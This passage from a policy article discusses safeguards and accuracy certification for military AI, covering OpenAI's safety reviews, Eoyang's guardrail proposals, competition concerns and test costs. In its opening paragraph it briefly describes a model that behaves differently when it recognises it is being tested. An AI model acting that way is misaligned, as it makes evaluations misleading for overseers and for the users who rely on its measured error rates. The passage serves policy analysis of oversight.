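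Some of the measures could still help the military. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its error rate in that test may not apply in service. Tamper-proof records would also help investigators after a mistaken strike, if the Pentagon kept them for models in use.

By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before it went to customers. The reviewers judge whether the protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI doesn't appear to require them to judge whether the model is accurate enough for a particular customer's work.

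OpenAI's proposals for legislation have the same emphasis. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked on the company's behalf for mandatory "capability-based" regulation, which wouldn't necessarily set a standard for accuracy. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the training guidelines would be enough but thought they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. That assessment may well be right about the danger of losing control of a model.

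### Usefulness and competition

Some defence specialists want safeguards because they expect them to make military AI more useful. Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, argues in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that some commercial restrictions make no sense for armed forces, whose work can include killing. But she thinks removing them without suitable replacements could have severe consequences. Hackers with a stolen password could misuse the tools, or a disgruntled service member could ask for help selling secrets. She also imagines a nuclear weapons guard whom chatbots have led into delusions. She wants the Pentagon and AI companies to decide which requests a system should block, redirect or report to a commander.

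Eoyang's examples concern dangerous users, so her safeguards wouldn't show that a model's answers are right. But her argument about usefulness also applies to accuracy. If linguists know that software has checked every number in a draft, they can spend their time looking for reversed meanings. Otherwise, they have to check everything or risk missing errors.

The opposite worry is that certification would penalise careful suppliers, who would spend months collecting evidence while less careful competitors won the contracts. OpenAI makes a related argument about training. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it says shared standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting those that take more precautions at a competitive disadvantage. The company says it paused some of its own work, at a cost, without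 knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. However, a body run by developers might concentrate on the dangers they already track.

This worry is reasonable for voluntary certification but weaker when one large buyer sets the rules, because the Pentagon could require the same evidence from every supplier and a company that refused would lose the contract. Smaller companies might then struggle to pay for the tests, unless the Pentagon ran them itself. Foreign suppliers to other armies could still ignore the requirement, and an enemy might field a useful model sooner.

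How much that matters depends on how long the tests take. For the captured-document tool, two linguists would separately translate each of the 300 test pages. At an hour a page, that is 600 hours, or about four weeks for four people. The trial with planted errors would take additional time, but the army could reuse the pages to test the next version if it kept them from the developer.
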